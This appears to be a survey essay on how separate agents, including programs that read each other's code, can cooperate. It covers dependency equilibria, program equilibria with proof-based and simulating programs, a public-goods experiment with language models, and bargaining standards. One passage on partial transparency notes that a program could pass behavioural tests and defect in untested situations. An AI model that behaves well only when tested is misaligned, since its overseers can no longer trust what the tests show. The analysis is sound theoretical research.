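None of these results shows that two particular agents are linked. The modeller supplies the sequence of distributions in a dependency equilibrium, the distribution q in an embedded equilibrium, and the prior probability α in the repeated game. Someone who thinks the other player's choice is independent of their own can accept all the theorems and still defect.

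Spohn and colleagues reply that choices can be correlated without affecting each other if they have a common cause. The two prisoners in the original story may have committed crimes together for years, and what they learned about each other could influence both choices. Treutlein's distant agents have no shared past, so any correlation between their choices must come from similar ways of making decisions. Treutlein also calls it too restrictive to assume that players hold the same beliefs about one another's acts, unless something like repeated interaction or mutual simulation gives them those beliefs.

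Meulemans and colleagues offer a more general argument, based on Occam's razor. A universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity, so an agent that favours simple hypotheses should give it more weight. This is a good reason not to set α to zero, but it doesn't determine α's value, because there are many more pairs of different policies than of identical ones, and their combined weight depends on the language in which the agent describes universes.

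It is also hard to say how similar two agents must be. In the repeated game, players are either exact copies or independent. Two versions of the same program, or two programs that learned from the same data, would fall in between. To apply the threshold of 5/7, such agents would have to estimate r, the strength of their link. Meulemans and colleagues measure similarity by how much an agent's policy reveals about its environment, but that measure also depends on the agent's prior.

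Experiments with language models might help answer this question, because people can copy a model exactly. Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, had models play a 20-round public goods game in pairs. In each round, a model received 10 points and decided how many to contribute to a common pool. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally. For each point it contributed, a model therefore lost 0.2 points if the other's contribution stayed the same, but gained 0.6 if the other also contributed an extra point.

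The researchers told the models either that they were playing "another AI agent" or that they were playing themselves. They paired GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4, and Llama 4 Maverick with Qwen3, and ran 100 games for each combination of instructions. Models that believed they were playing themselves didn't consistently cooperate more. When both had instructions to prioritise the common good, that belief lowered average contributions by between 0.4 and 2.8 points per round, depending on the model. When both had instructions to maximise their own payoff, it raised them by between 2.0 and 3.3 points. (One sentence in the paper reports a decrease for the selfish pairs, but the table of results shows an increase.)

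These effects mostly shrank or disappeared when Long and Teplica reworded the instructions and stopped repeating the opponent's name each round and asking for reasons. Among the selfish pairs, two models then contributed slightly more and two slightly less. The experiment is also a poor test of superrationality because the models in these pairings were not really playing themselves and could reward or punish each other over 20 rounds.

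### Linking policies instead of acts

Meulemans and colleagues' agents are not updateless, though they cooperate with their twins. They condition on everything they observe and then treat their next act as evidence, so they would keep their $100 after Omega's coin lands tails. Meulemans and colleagues mention versions of decision theory that evaluate whole policies, but set them aside as hard to formalise in their framework.

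Dependency equilibrium is easier to adapt, because its definition works for any finite set of strategies. We can let p be a distribution over combinations of deterministic policies and use *ex ante* expected utilities as the payoffs. A policy with positive probability must then be best for its agent, given what choosing each policy implies about the others' policies. The folk theorem also applies to this game.

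Being updateless often makes no difference. Suppose an updateless agent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma also judges each round separately, and is choosing its policy for the next round after a run of mutual defection. The choice matters if the other player is a copy, which has prior probability α, or an independent player that has made the same moves so far, which has prior probability (1 − α)m. Cooperating gains 1 in the first case and loses 1 in the second, so the agent cooperates if α > (1 − α)m, the same threshold as before. An updateless agent can also wait for evidence, by choosing a policy that depends on it.

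The difference appears when linked agents observe different things. For example, the cloned guard and inmate can rely on each other to cooperate if they choose whole policies.

For agents that are not copies, policies can be harder to link than acts. Take the version of Chicken in which the row driver's car may be armoured. She has four deterministic policies and the column driver has two, so there is no obvious sense in which they could choose "the same" one. The game has a mixed Nash equilibrium worth 2.25 to her and 2 to him. By the folk theorem, any combination of policies that is at least as good for both is a dependency equilibrium. Two such combinations are:

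- both always swerve, which is worth 3 to each
- he swerves and she goes straight only if her car is armoured, which is worth 3.25 to her and 2.5 to him.

Neither outcome is a Nash equilibrium, so the drivers can reach one only if they believe their choices are linked. But she prefers the second outcome and he prefers the first. If her prior links his swerving to her policy of going straight when armoured, and his prior links her swerving to his own swerving, they will aim for different outcomes.

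## What changes when agents can read each other's code?

Neither driver in Chicken can see the other's policy, so both have to rely on beliefs about how their policies are linked. If the policies are computer programs, each program can read the other's code before it acts and respond to it.

### Choosing a program

A program game starts with an ordinary game, such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. Instead of choosing acts, the players submit programs. Each program receives the source code of the other players' programs as input, and its output is an act or a probability distribution over acts. If two players submit programs p₁ and p₂, player 1's payoff is

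u₁(p₁(p₂), p₂(p₁)),

where p₁(p₂) is what p₁ does after reading p₂. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this game.

In a program game, each player's policy is a program that observes the opponent's program. Each program therefore observes the other player's entire policy, whereas in the ultimatum game only the responder observes what the other player has chosen. The definition of equilibrium still holds the other player's program fixed when a player considers a change, but the other player's act can vary because their program may respond to the change.

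The programs behave like updateless agents even if their designers aren't updateless. An updating agent that treated the other program's act as fixed would read the code, conclude that the opponent would cooperate, and defect to get 5 instead of 3. A program can cooperate in that situation because its designer chose the response in advance.

### Cooperating only with copies

The simplest cooperative program for the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to papers by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. If both players submit this copy-checker, they both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so two copy-checkers are in equilibrium. Neither player has to believe that their choices are linked, since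 even a causal reasoner does best by submitting a copy-checker if the other player has.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, extended the idea to any finite game. The theorem uses each player's threat point, which is the payoff to which the others can hold that player if they try to keep it as low as possible:

vᵢ = min over s₋ᵢ of max over sᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Tennenholtz's folk theorem states that a combination of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if it meets two conditions:

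- the players could produce it by each randomising independently
- every player gets at least their threat point.

To reach such payoffs, the players all submit the same text. It lists an agreed strategy for each player and the strategies the others should use to punish any player who deviates. If all the texts match, each program plays its agreed strategy. If one player's text differs, the other programs hold that player to the threat point. In a two-player game, no equilibrium can give a player less than that, because the player could submit a program that ignores the other's code and plays the safest strategy.

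In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the threat point is 1. If one player always cooperates and the other cooperates with probability q, the first gets 3q and the second gets 5 − 2q. Every value of q from 1/3 to 1 gives a program equilibrium, so the payoffs can be as unequal as 1 and 4⅓. In Chicken, the threat point is also 1, so both drivers swerving is a program equilibrium, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium of Chicken itself.

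These equilibria are fragile because they depend on the programs' exact text. In an interview, *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld points out that an extra space would break them. Writing "if the programs differ, defect, else cooperate" instead of "if the programs are equal, cooperate, else defect" would also break them. Designers who can talk beforehand may agree on a text, but those who work separately will hardly ever write the same one. Looser checks can be worse. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which some programs looked for particular words in the opponent's code. He thinks the winning program contained those words but defected anyway.

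### Cooperating on the strength of a proof

A sturdier program would respond to what the opponent does, however the opponent's code is written. One such program, which we can call a prover, searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Oesterheld attributes this design to unpublished work by Slepnev.

If a prover's proof system proves only true statements, the prover never cooperates with an opponent that defects, so no opponent can get more than 3 against it. If two provers cooperate with each other, they are in equilibrium.

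Both agents cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. This isn't obvious, since each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, and one might expect that circularity to leave them both without a proof.

Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that can reason about their own proofs, such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. According to the theorem, if such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" for any statement S, then it can prove S. The system can therefore prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements it can already prove. This is surprising, because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove this about every statement, even a false one.

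For two identical provers, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let S be the statement "the prover cooperates with its copy".
2. Suppose S has a proof. The prover is looking for a proof that its opponent cooperates, and a proof of S is exactly that. It finds the proof and cooperates, so S is true.
3. Step 2 relies only on the prover's code, so the formal system can reproduce it. The system can therefore prove "if S has a proof, then S is true".
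4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. Both provers find a proof and cooperate.

If S is "both programs cooperate", the same reasoning works for two provers that different people wrote in different ways.

A real program can't search through all possible proofs. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) studies provers that check every string of up to k characters, in alphabetical order. Two such provers still cooperate with each other if k is large enough.

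Critch and colleagues also study a more trusting prover, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. If it can only search for proofs of up to 10 characters, it cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds a proof and defects.

Two trusting provers defect against each other if their search limit is large enough, even though they seem more likely to cooperate than two ordinary provers because each cooperates by default. The argument is the same as before, with "defects" in place of "cooperates". Results like this led Critch and colleagues to question whether program equilibrium is the right place to start. If designers can't foresee the outcome of a single game between their programs, it makes little sense to assume the designers are in equilibrium.

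Critch and colleagues left open what happens when an ordinary prover meets a trusting one. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved that the ordinary prover defects and the trusting one cooperates, whatever their shared search limit. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the code of one program gives the code of the other. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns any proof into another proof of the same length, so the two programs must do opposite things when they meet. The ordinary prover never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

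Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Their work is about 159,000 lines long, covers provers with limited searches, and shows where the known methods stop working.

An ordinary prover cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 5 by defecting. A "prudent" prover tries to take advantage of such programs. Before cooperating, it also requires a proof that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with copies of itself and with ordinary provers if its proof search has no limit and it may assume, for this second proof, that arithmetic is consistent.

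If its search is limited, the prudent prover may have to prove that its opponent's search for a proof will fail. Nobody knows whether such a proof can fit within the same limit. If it can't, prudent provers defect against each other.

### Copying a simulated opponent

Proofs about a program such as a large neural network may be impossible to find, but an agent can still run the program. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that runs its opponent, which we can call a simulator. With a small probability e, the simulator cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program against the simulator's own program and copies the opponent's action.

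If simulators never cooperated immediately, two of them would simulate each other forever, like Carol and Dave in matching pennies. But each run cooperates immediately with probability e, which ends the chain. The probability that the chain continues beyond n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. The average number of runs is 1/e, or ten if e is 10%. The last run cooperates and each earlier run copies the one after it, so two simulators always cooperate. They follow the same rule as the prisoners with a reflective oracle, but they don't need the oracle.

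To see when two simulators are in equilibrium, suppose one player submits a simulator and the other submits a program that cooperates with it with probability c. The simulated opponent receives the same input as the real one, so it also cooperates with probability c. The simulator therefore cooperates with probability

p = e + (1 − e)c.

The simulated run and the real one use separate random numbers, so the two players' acts are independent. With the usual payoffs, the opponent's expected payoff is

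3cp + 5(1 − c)p + (1 − c)(1 − p) = 1 + 4e + (3 − 5e)c − (1 − e)c².

An opponent that always cooperates gets 3, and one that always defects gets 1 + 4e. Always defecting is therefore no better than always cooperating if e is at most ½. But we also have to check opponents that cooperate only sometimes. The slope of the payoff curve is

3 − 5e − 2(1 − e)c,

which falls as c rises and reaches 1 − 3e at c = 1. If e is at most 1/3, the slope is never negative, so the opponent does best by always cooperating. If e is greater than 1/3, the opponent gains by defecting occasionally. For example, when e is 0.4, always defecting earns only 2.6, but cooperating five times out of six earns about 3.02.

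The limit on e depends on the payoffs. Oesterheld's 2022 paper gives a limit of 2/3 for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector earns 4 instead of 5.

Unlike a prover, a simulator sometimes cooperates with a program that always defects, so it averages 1 − e against that program instead of the prover's 1.

Oesterheld shows that a prover and a simulator cooperate with each other. If there is a proof that the simulator cooperates, the prover cooperates. The simulator then cooperates too, because it either does so immediately or copies the prover. The proof system can reproduce this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that the simulator cooperates. A prudent prover with an unlimited search also cooperates with a simulator, as long as it tolerates the simulator's small chance of cooperating with a defector. A copy-checker defects against all three programs.

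This makes it reasonable to call provers and simulators robust, but robustness still has no formal definition in this field, and Oesterheld told Filan that a game theorist had found the lack of one strange. For instance, it is hard to say how severely a program should punish an opponent that cooperates 95% of the time.

### More players and shared random numbers

A simulator with two opponents would have to simulate both. Each simulation would then start 2(1 − e) new simulations on average, so if e is less than ½, the simulations multiply and may never end. With e at 10%, the probability that they all end is at most 1/9.

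In some games, a program only needs to simulate one opponent, chosen at random. In a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, a player who defects punishes both of the others, so nobody needs to know who defected first. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, describe a game in which simulating one opponent isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. If player 1's program simulates player 2 and sees it defect, it can't tell whom to punish, because player 2 may be defecting only because it simulated player 3 and saw player 3 defect.

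Cooper and colleagues solve this with a program that uses random numbers to pick a "time step". At the first step, it acts without simulating anyone. At any later step, it simulates all the players at every earlier step by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive. The simulations only go back in time, so they eventually end. They also give the program the full history of an imaginary repeated game, which shows who defected first.

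What such programs can achieve depends on whether they all have access to the same random numbers:

| Programs | Payoffs they can reach in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Programs that compare texts | Any that independent strategies can produce and that give everyone at least their threat point |
| Simulators with shared random numbers | Any that independent or correlated strategies can produce and that give everyone more than their threat point |
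| Simulators without shared random numbers | Only some of those that independent strategies can produce |

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the last case with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If they all cooperate, they get 10 each. A pirate who defects takes 14 and leaves nothing for those who cooperate, though at most two pirates can do this. If two pirates hire lawyers, everyone gets 9, but one lawyer can't stop a defector.

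Everyone's threat point is at most 9, so programs that compare texts can make cooperation an equilibrium. Programs that simulate each other without shared random numbers can't, because pirate 1 can get more than the 10 she gets from cooperation by defecting three quarters of the time. She can do this in a way that the other two each detect with a probability of at most ¾, independently of each other. If they respond by defecting, she still gets at least 10.65 on average. If they respond by hiring lawyers, she gets at least 10.75, because often only one of them does so.

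Cooper and colleagues show that no program can solve this problem if it uses the other programs' code only to run it, unless it can punish others by refusing to halt. With shared random numbers, the two punishers can act together, just as a shared coin let the forgetful kicker match her two choices.

If each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act, simulators without shared random numbers can still reach any payoffs that independent strategies can produce and that give everyone more than their threat point. The game in which player 1 punishes the others has this form, so full cooperation is possible there.

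It can also help to run more than one simulation. In another of Cooper and colleagues' examples, player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. Sending it doubles it to $6, and player 2 then either keeps everything or returns $4. Suppose player 2's program returns the $4 with probability f. If player 1's program runs it once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns $4, player 2 expects

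f · [2f + 6(1 − f)] = 6f² − 4f² + 6f(1 − f) − 4f² + 4f² − 2f² + 2f² = 6f − 4f².

Player 2's expected payoff is highest at f = ¾, where it is $2.25, so player 2 does better by cheating a quarter of the time than by always returning the money, which yields $2. If player 1's program runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if both return $4, player 2 expects 6f² − 4f³. This increases up to f = 1, so player 2 now does best by always returning the money.

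### When the code is only partly visible

Players rarely have full access to each other's code, so Duclaux and colleagues also study programs that receive only partial information about the opponent. Each program receives a probability distribution over the programs the opponent might have submitted, and this distribution depends on the one actually submitted. With full transparency, the distribution identifies the opponent's actual program. With no transparency, the distribution is the same whatever the opponent submits, so choosing a program amounts to choosing an act in the original game.

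Between these extremes, the possible equilibria depend on whether a player can change what its program does without changing what the other program learns about it. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can always do this, pure program equilibria lead to the same outcomes as the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player could replace a cooperative program with one that defects but looks the same to the opponent, who would go on cooperating. For example, if players saw only how a program behaves in a set of tests, a program could pass them and defect in any situation the tests don't cover.

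More transparency doesn't remove the old equilibria. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma however much they reveal, since neither responds to the other.

Duclaux and colleagues also calculated the equilibria of a Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, including provers and simulators. They measured transparency as the share of a program's uncertainty about its opponent's identity that the information removes. Except for those that always make the same move, the programs cooperate only if they assign a high enough probability to facing an opponent they would cooperate with under full transparency.

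When the required probability was 80% and the information was about behaviour, an equilibrium with full cooperation existed at a transparency of 48% but not at 47%. When the required probability was 50%, a transparency of 14% was enough. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

These thresholds depend on the list of programs and on whether proofs that a search fails can fit within the search limit, which is an open question. Duclaux and colleagues assumed that they don't fit. If they do, high transparency still makes full cooperation possible, but there is no longer a single threshold.

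### Repeated games in disguise

Oesterheld compares the simulator to tit for tat, with the simulator's immediate cooperation corresponding to the first move. Demski interprets the prover similarly in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*. One can work out what provers do by imagining a series of rounds, where a statement counts as provable in a given round if it was true in every earlier one. The first round has no earlier rounds, so everything counts as provable and the prover cooperates. It keeps cooperating until the opponent defects, then defects in every later round.

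Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. Two provers never set it off, so they cooperate in every round. A program that always defects sets it off in the first round. The prover's real behaviour is what it eventually settles on, so against this program it defects.

Demski had hoped that updateless agents would recognise one another and find a cooperative solution, and considers provers one of the best models of how they might do this. But if a prover is really playing grim trigger, the folk theorem for repeated games becomes a worry, because it allows very bad equilibria as well as good ones. Demski also thinks the comparison with grim trigger suggests that even updateless agents need something like learning to reach an equilibrium, though they may learn only from imaginary rounds.

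Slepnev helped invent the prover but had doubts about the approach early on. In the comments on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he recalls predicting that it would lead to "a zoo of solutions" rather than a single best one, and says this is what happened. Demski thought Slepnev might well be right about game theory in general, but had recently become more hopeful.

Tennenholtz's theorem partly supports Slepnev's complaint, because designers can disagree about which equilibrium to aim for. For example, one designer might submit a text that has the other player always cooperate and the designer's own program cooperate half the time. If the other player submits the same text, the designer gets 4 and the other player gets 1.5. If the other player instead submits a text with the roles reversed, the texts don't match, so both programs defect and each player gets 1.

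## How could updateless agents settle on one equilibrium?

Each designer's text would have worked if the other had submitted the same one. The problem of agreeing on one of several equilibria is called equilibrium selection. Linked choices and readable code make it harder, because they add good equilibria without removing the bad ones. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with eight programs, Duclaux and colleagues found 21 extreme equilibria under full transparency. These are the corner points, and mixing them produces the rest. They fall into three groups. The players always cooperate in one group and always defect in another, and the third is a single equilibrium in which they cooperate some of the time.

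*General Social Agents* (2025) mentions an ordinary game with 10,051 symmetric equilibria, in which all players use the same strategy, and notes that nobody has found a generally accepted rule for choosing among them. The paper uses John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 procedure, which always returns exactly one equilibrium. In the paper's games with several symmetric equilibria, the procedure picked one that was better for everyone than all the others in 328 cases and a risk-dominant one in 1,026 cases. A risk-dominant equilibrium is roughly the safer choice for a player who is unsure what the others will do.

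The two criteria conflict in the Stag Hunt. Both hunters prefer the equilibrium where they hunt stag, but hunting hare earns 3 and hunting stag earns 2 against someone equally likely to hunt either animal. In Chicken, the only symmetric equilibrium is the mixed one, in which the drivers crash a quarter of the time. Agents that all used the same procedure to choose an equilibrium would at least reach the same one, but they would first have to settle on the procedure.

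### There is no best player

In the comments on *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Slepnev argued that games with several players have no best player. A driver does best to swerve against an opponent who always goes straight, but to go straight against one who swerves whenever he predicts that the other will go straight. The driver could try to tell these opponents apart, but a third kind might crash into anyone who does that. The best policy therefore depends on who the other players are, and so does the best theory for choosing a policy. Slepnev didn't take this as a reason to give up on updateless decision theory, which he thought solved part of the problem.

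A single agent faces a similar problem, since no coat is best in all weather. But it can choose the best coat given its beliefs about the weather, and the weather doesn't depend on what the agent is expected to wear. A driver's beliefs about her opponent are harder to justify, because his choice depends on his beliefs about her.

### Learning from repeated play

In most explanations of how players reach an equilibrium, they learn it by playing repeatedly, in reality or in imagination. In fictitious play, for example, each player best-responds to how often the other has chosen each act so far. A hunter who has seen the other hunt stag in more than three quarters of the rounds hunts stag too. The early rounds therefore determine which equilibrium the hunters reach.

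Even players who learn from everything they see may not reach an equilibrium. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, proves for a large class of games that no beliefs let players learn a reasonably varied set of strategies while their own best responses stay within that set. According to *Fixed points in mortal population games*, Foster and Young showed that rational players who are uncertain about the payoffs fail to learn each other's strategies in almost all two-player games. But Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, argues that players only need to be able to learn optimal play, not every possible strategy, and that they can do this in an important class of games that includes coordination games. These results concern whether players approach some equilibrium, and leave open which one.

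Demski finds it odd to use repeated play to explain what agents do in a game they play once. If the rounds matter to the players, the folk theorem for repeated games applies. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is then possible but not certain, so the players in effect face a Stag Hunt. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) proves a similar folk theorem for learners with limited computing power. These learners can learn to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where fictitious play always ends in defection, but the theorem doesn't single out cooperation.

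An updateless agent has less information to guide its choice, because it chooses its policy without using its experience of similar opponents. It could choose a policy of learning from them, but it would still have to decide which learning policy to use. In Chicken, a driver who adapts slowly can teach a quick learner to swerve. Both drivers would like to be the slow one, so the choice between learning policies is another game of Chicken.

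### Separate veils of ignorance

Some moral philosophers, most famously John Rawls, ask which rules people would agree on behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. The cloned guard and inmate similarly choose a policy before learning their roles. Might all updateless agents cooperate this way?

Demski thinks not, because nothing ensures that they are behind the same veil. A single agent's instances share one prior, so they agree about what they are ignorant of, but separate agents have no reason to share a prior once they set aside what they have learned. An agent that stays behind its own veil also can't find out what the others' veils look like.

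The guard and the inmate show how much a difference in priors can matter. Suppose they are no longer clones, but each still assumes that the other will choose the same policy as itself. For an agent that expects to be the guard with probability r:

- cooperating in both roles is worth 4r + 3(1 − r) = 3 + r
- defecting as guard and cooperating as inmate is worth 6r − 5(1 − r) = 11r − 5.

Defecting as guard is better if r is greater than 0.8. If one agent's prior gives r = 0.9 and the other's gives r = 0.5, the first plans to defect as guard and the second plans to cooperate in both roles. If the first becomes the guard, it gets 6 and the other gets −5.

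Demski suggests that agents might learn to be updateless. One would require a learning agent to eventually handle problems like counterfactual mugging as an updateless agent would, instead of fixing a prior and hoping that it works out. The agent would then learn its veil, which might reflect the real possibilities well enough to resemble other agents' veils. Demski says it is unclear whether this would help agents coordinate.

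### A shared standard of fairness

Agents with different goals might still agree on what counts as a fair compromise. The best-known standard is the Nash bargaining solution. Let d₁ and d₂ be what the players get if they fail to agree, which is called the disagreement point. The solution is the achievable pair of payoffs that maximises

(u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂),

among those that give each player at least its disagreement payoff.

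Take the version of Chicken where the row driver's car may be armoured. The drivers had two candidates for a compromise and preferred different ones. If the disagreement point is the mixed Nash equilibrium, worth 2.25 to her and 2 to him, the gains are:

| Joint policy | Her gain | His gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always swerve | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| He swerves, and she goes straight only if armoured | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

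No other joint policy or lottery has a higher product than 0.75, so the solution is for both drivers always to swerve.

But the answer depends on the disagreement point. Suppose that without an agreement they would play the equilibrium in which he goes straight and she does so only if her car is armoured. This equilibrium is worth 1.25 to her and 3 to him. The solution is then a lottery in which both swerve with probability 9/16 and he alone goes straight with probability 7/16. She expects about 2.13 and he about 3.44. If they would instead play the equilibrium in which she always goes straight and he swerves, no change can help him without hurting her, so the solution keeps that equilibrium. Each driver therefore prefers a different equilibrium as the disagreement point, so they still have a conflict to settle.

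*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* discusses this problem for agents that never actually negotiate and so have no obvious default. One option, which Nash proposed, is to let each player choose a threat that strengthens its bargaining position. Treutlein shows that this can leave a player worse off than in a Nash equilibrium.

Treutlein still thinks the Nash bargaining solution could serve as a Schelling point, an option that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* gives a simple example of such a point. Three players win a prize if they put the letters A, B and C in the same order, and most people choose ABC. The Nash solution stands out because it is the only one that meets four conditions:

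- it is Pareto optimal
- it doesn't depend on the units in which each player's utility is measured
- it doesn't depend on the players' names
- it stays the same if options that nobody would have chosen disappear.

The Nash bargaining solution also emerges from a model in which two players take turns making offers, as the risk that negotiations break down between offers approaches zero. Treutlein adds that the solution is simple enough for others to discover early, and that searches find more than ten times as many papers on it as on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, although Nash's fame may explain some of that difference.

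It does have rivals, and they can give very different results. Suppose that Ann and Ben are dividing 10 units again, but Ben can now use up to 8 of them:

| Standard | What it maximises or equalises | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest product of gains | 5 | 5 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Same fraction of each player's maximum | 5.56 | 4.44 |
| Egalitarian | Largest payoff for the worse-off player | 5 | 5 |
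| Relative utilitarian | Largest sum of those fractions | 2 | 8 |

*Rational Bargaining* (2026) derives the relative utilitarian solution from its own list of conditions. It also describes a bargaining procedure that an arbitrator can use to reach this solution without knowing the players' utilities. In *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026), two agents choose among correlated equilibria by one of four standards: Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky, egalitarian or utilitarian. The standard can affect which strategies they end up with.

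Players may favour different standards. Conley and Chakravorti (2004), in *Bargaining efficiency and the repeated prisoners' dilemma*, consider players who randomise between their favourite solutions. However, the average of two Pareto optimal outcomes is often not Pareto optimal. Players who can't agree to randomise may end up like Ann and Ben in the commitment race, each insisting on a different standard.

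### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

Yudkowsky's informal rule for the ultimatum game limits the damage from such disagreements. Suppose the players are dividing $100 and the responder thinks that an equal split is fair. It accepts any offer of $50 or more, and refuses a lower offer of x dollars with probability

(50 − x)/(100 − x).

The proposer keeps 100 − x if the responder accepts, which happens with probability 50/(100 − x). The proposer's expected payoff is therefore $50 for every offer from $0 to $50, so it gains nothing by offering less than $50. If the responder refuses these lower offers slightly more often, the proposer does strictly better by offering $50.

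Now suppose the proposer sincerely believes that a 60/40 split is fair and offers $40. The responder refuses one time in six. The proposer gets $50 on average and the responder gets $33.33, so they lose $16.67 between them. The further apart their ideas of fairness, the more they lose:

| Offer | Chance of refusal | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 0 | $50 | $50 |
| $40 | 1/6 | $50 | $33.33 |
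| $30 | 2/7 | $50 | $21.43 |
| $20 | 3/8 | $50 | $12.50 |

A responder who refused every offer below $50 would get nothing in the last three rows. One who accepted everything would get more from a stubborn proposer, but would encourage others to offer less. For example, suppose a share z of proposers always offer $40, and the rest offer $50 to a responder who follows the rule but $40 to one who accepts everything. Accepting everything then earns $40, while following the rule earns 50 − 16.67z dollars on average, which is more if z is less than 60%.

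The rule assumes that some proposers can predict the responder's policy, and it gives no basis for the figure of $50. A higher threshold invites fewer people to take advantage, but it also makes the responder refuse more offers from people who think they are being fair. An updateless responder has to balance these effects using its prior over proposers.

Agents can also limit the damage by changing what happens when coordination fails. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé study this for programs that can read each other's code in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). A safe Pareto improvement changes how the players' agents behave so that everyone does at least as well as under their default play. In Chicken, two programs that would otherwise crash might agree on a milder collision.

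The comparison takes the default as given, but drivers who know in advance that crashes will be milder may take more risks. In the mixed equilibrium of ordinary Chicken, raising the value of a crash from 0 to ½ raises each driver's chance of going straight from ½ to ⅔ and lowers each driver's expected payoff from 2 to 1⅔.

### Maximising one weighted sum

Agents could also cooperate by all maximising the same weighted sum of their utilities. If the weights are all positive, the outcome is Pareto optimal. Treutlein shows that agents must use the same weights to reach a Pareto optimal outcome when each agent's utility is a sum of separate contributions from each agent's acts, and the limits of what each agent can achieve form a smooth curve or surface.

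One of Treutlein's examples shows why. Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5, and each can divide them between Alice's goals and Bob's. Alice's utility is the total number of units spent on her goals. Bob's utility has diminishing returns in each person's contribution, and x units from one person add √(2x). If each spends everything on their own goals, Alice's utility is 10 and Bob's is about 3.16.

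Suppose instead that each maximises Alice's utility plus w times Bob's, which means spending w²/2 units on Bob's goals:

| Weight Alice uses | Weight Bob uses | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 14 | 2 |

When Alice and Bob use different weights, they waste a unit. Bob's utility grows fastest when they contribute equally to his goals, but Alice spends too little on them and Bob spends too much.

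The last row shows that a shared weight isn't enough to make both better off, since Bob gets 2, less than he would get without any compromise. The Nash bargaining solution corresponds to a weight of about 1.92, which gives Alice 11.3 and Bob 3.84. But if agents need a bargaining solution to find the weights, they still have to agree on which bargaining solution to use.

It is tempting to avoid this by putting everyone's utilities on a common scale, for instance by giving them all the same variance, and then adding them up. Treutlein warns that this can also leave someone worse off. In this game, player 1 chooses the row and player 2 the column:

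| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **B** | −1, 3 | −4, 2 |

Without a compromise, player 1 chooses A and player 2 chooses a, so both get 0. The two players' utilities have the same variance across the four outcomes, so normalising them doesn't change their relative weight. The largest sum of their utilities is −1 + 3 = 2, which requires player 1 to choose B and lose 1.

Treutlein argues that a rational player, even an updateless one, would refuse to take part, because a compromise has to be worthwhile under the player's prior. An agent whose prior gave it an even chance of being either player would accept, since it would expect to gain 1. So the compromise works only if the agents share a prior that leaves them uncertain enough about which player they will be.

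### Choosing a joint policy

UDT 1.1 coordinates the instances of one agent by choosing a whole policy for all of them. One suggestion is to do the same for several agents by choosing a whole profile of policies. Each agent would look for the profile π that maximises

F(EU₁(π), …, EUₙ(π)),

where F is a social choice rule, which combines the agents' expected utilities into a single score. Each agent would then carry out its own part of the profile. If all the agents have the same utility function and prior, any sensible F gives the result of UDT 1.1.

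In the armoured version of Chicken, the sum of the payoffs, their product and the smaller of the two are all highest when both drivers always swerve. So the drivers could coordinate here even if they disagreed about F, though they can't count on that in general. But this profile isn't a Nash equilibrium, because one driver could get 4 instead of 3 by always going straight. The proposal therefore also requires that the drivers are linked, can read each other's code, or follow the rule even when they could gain by breaking it.

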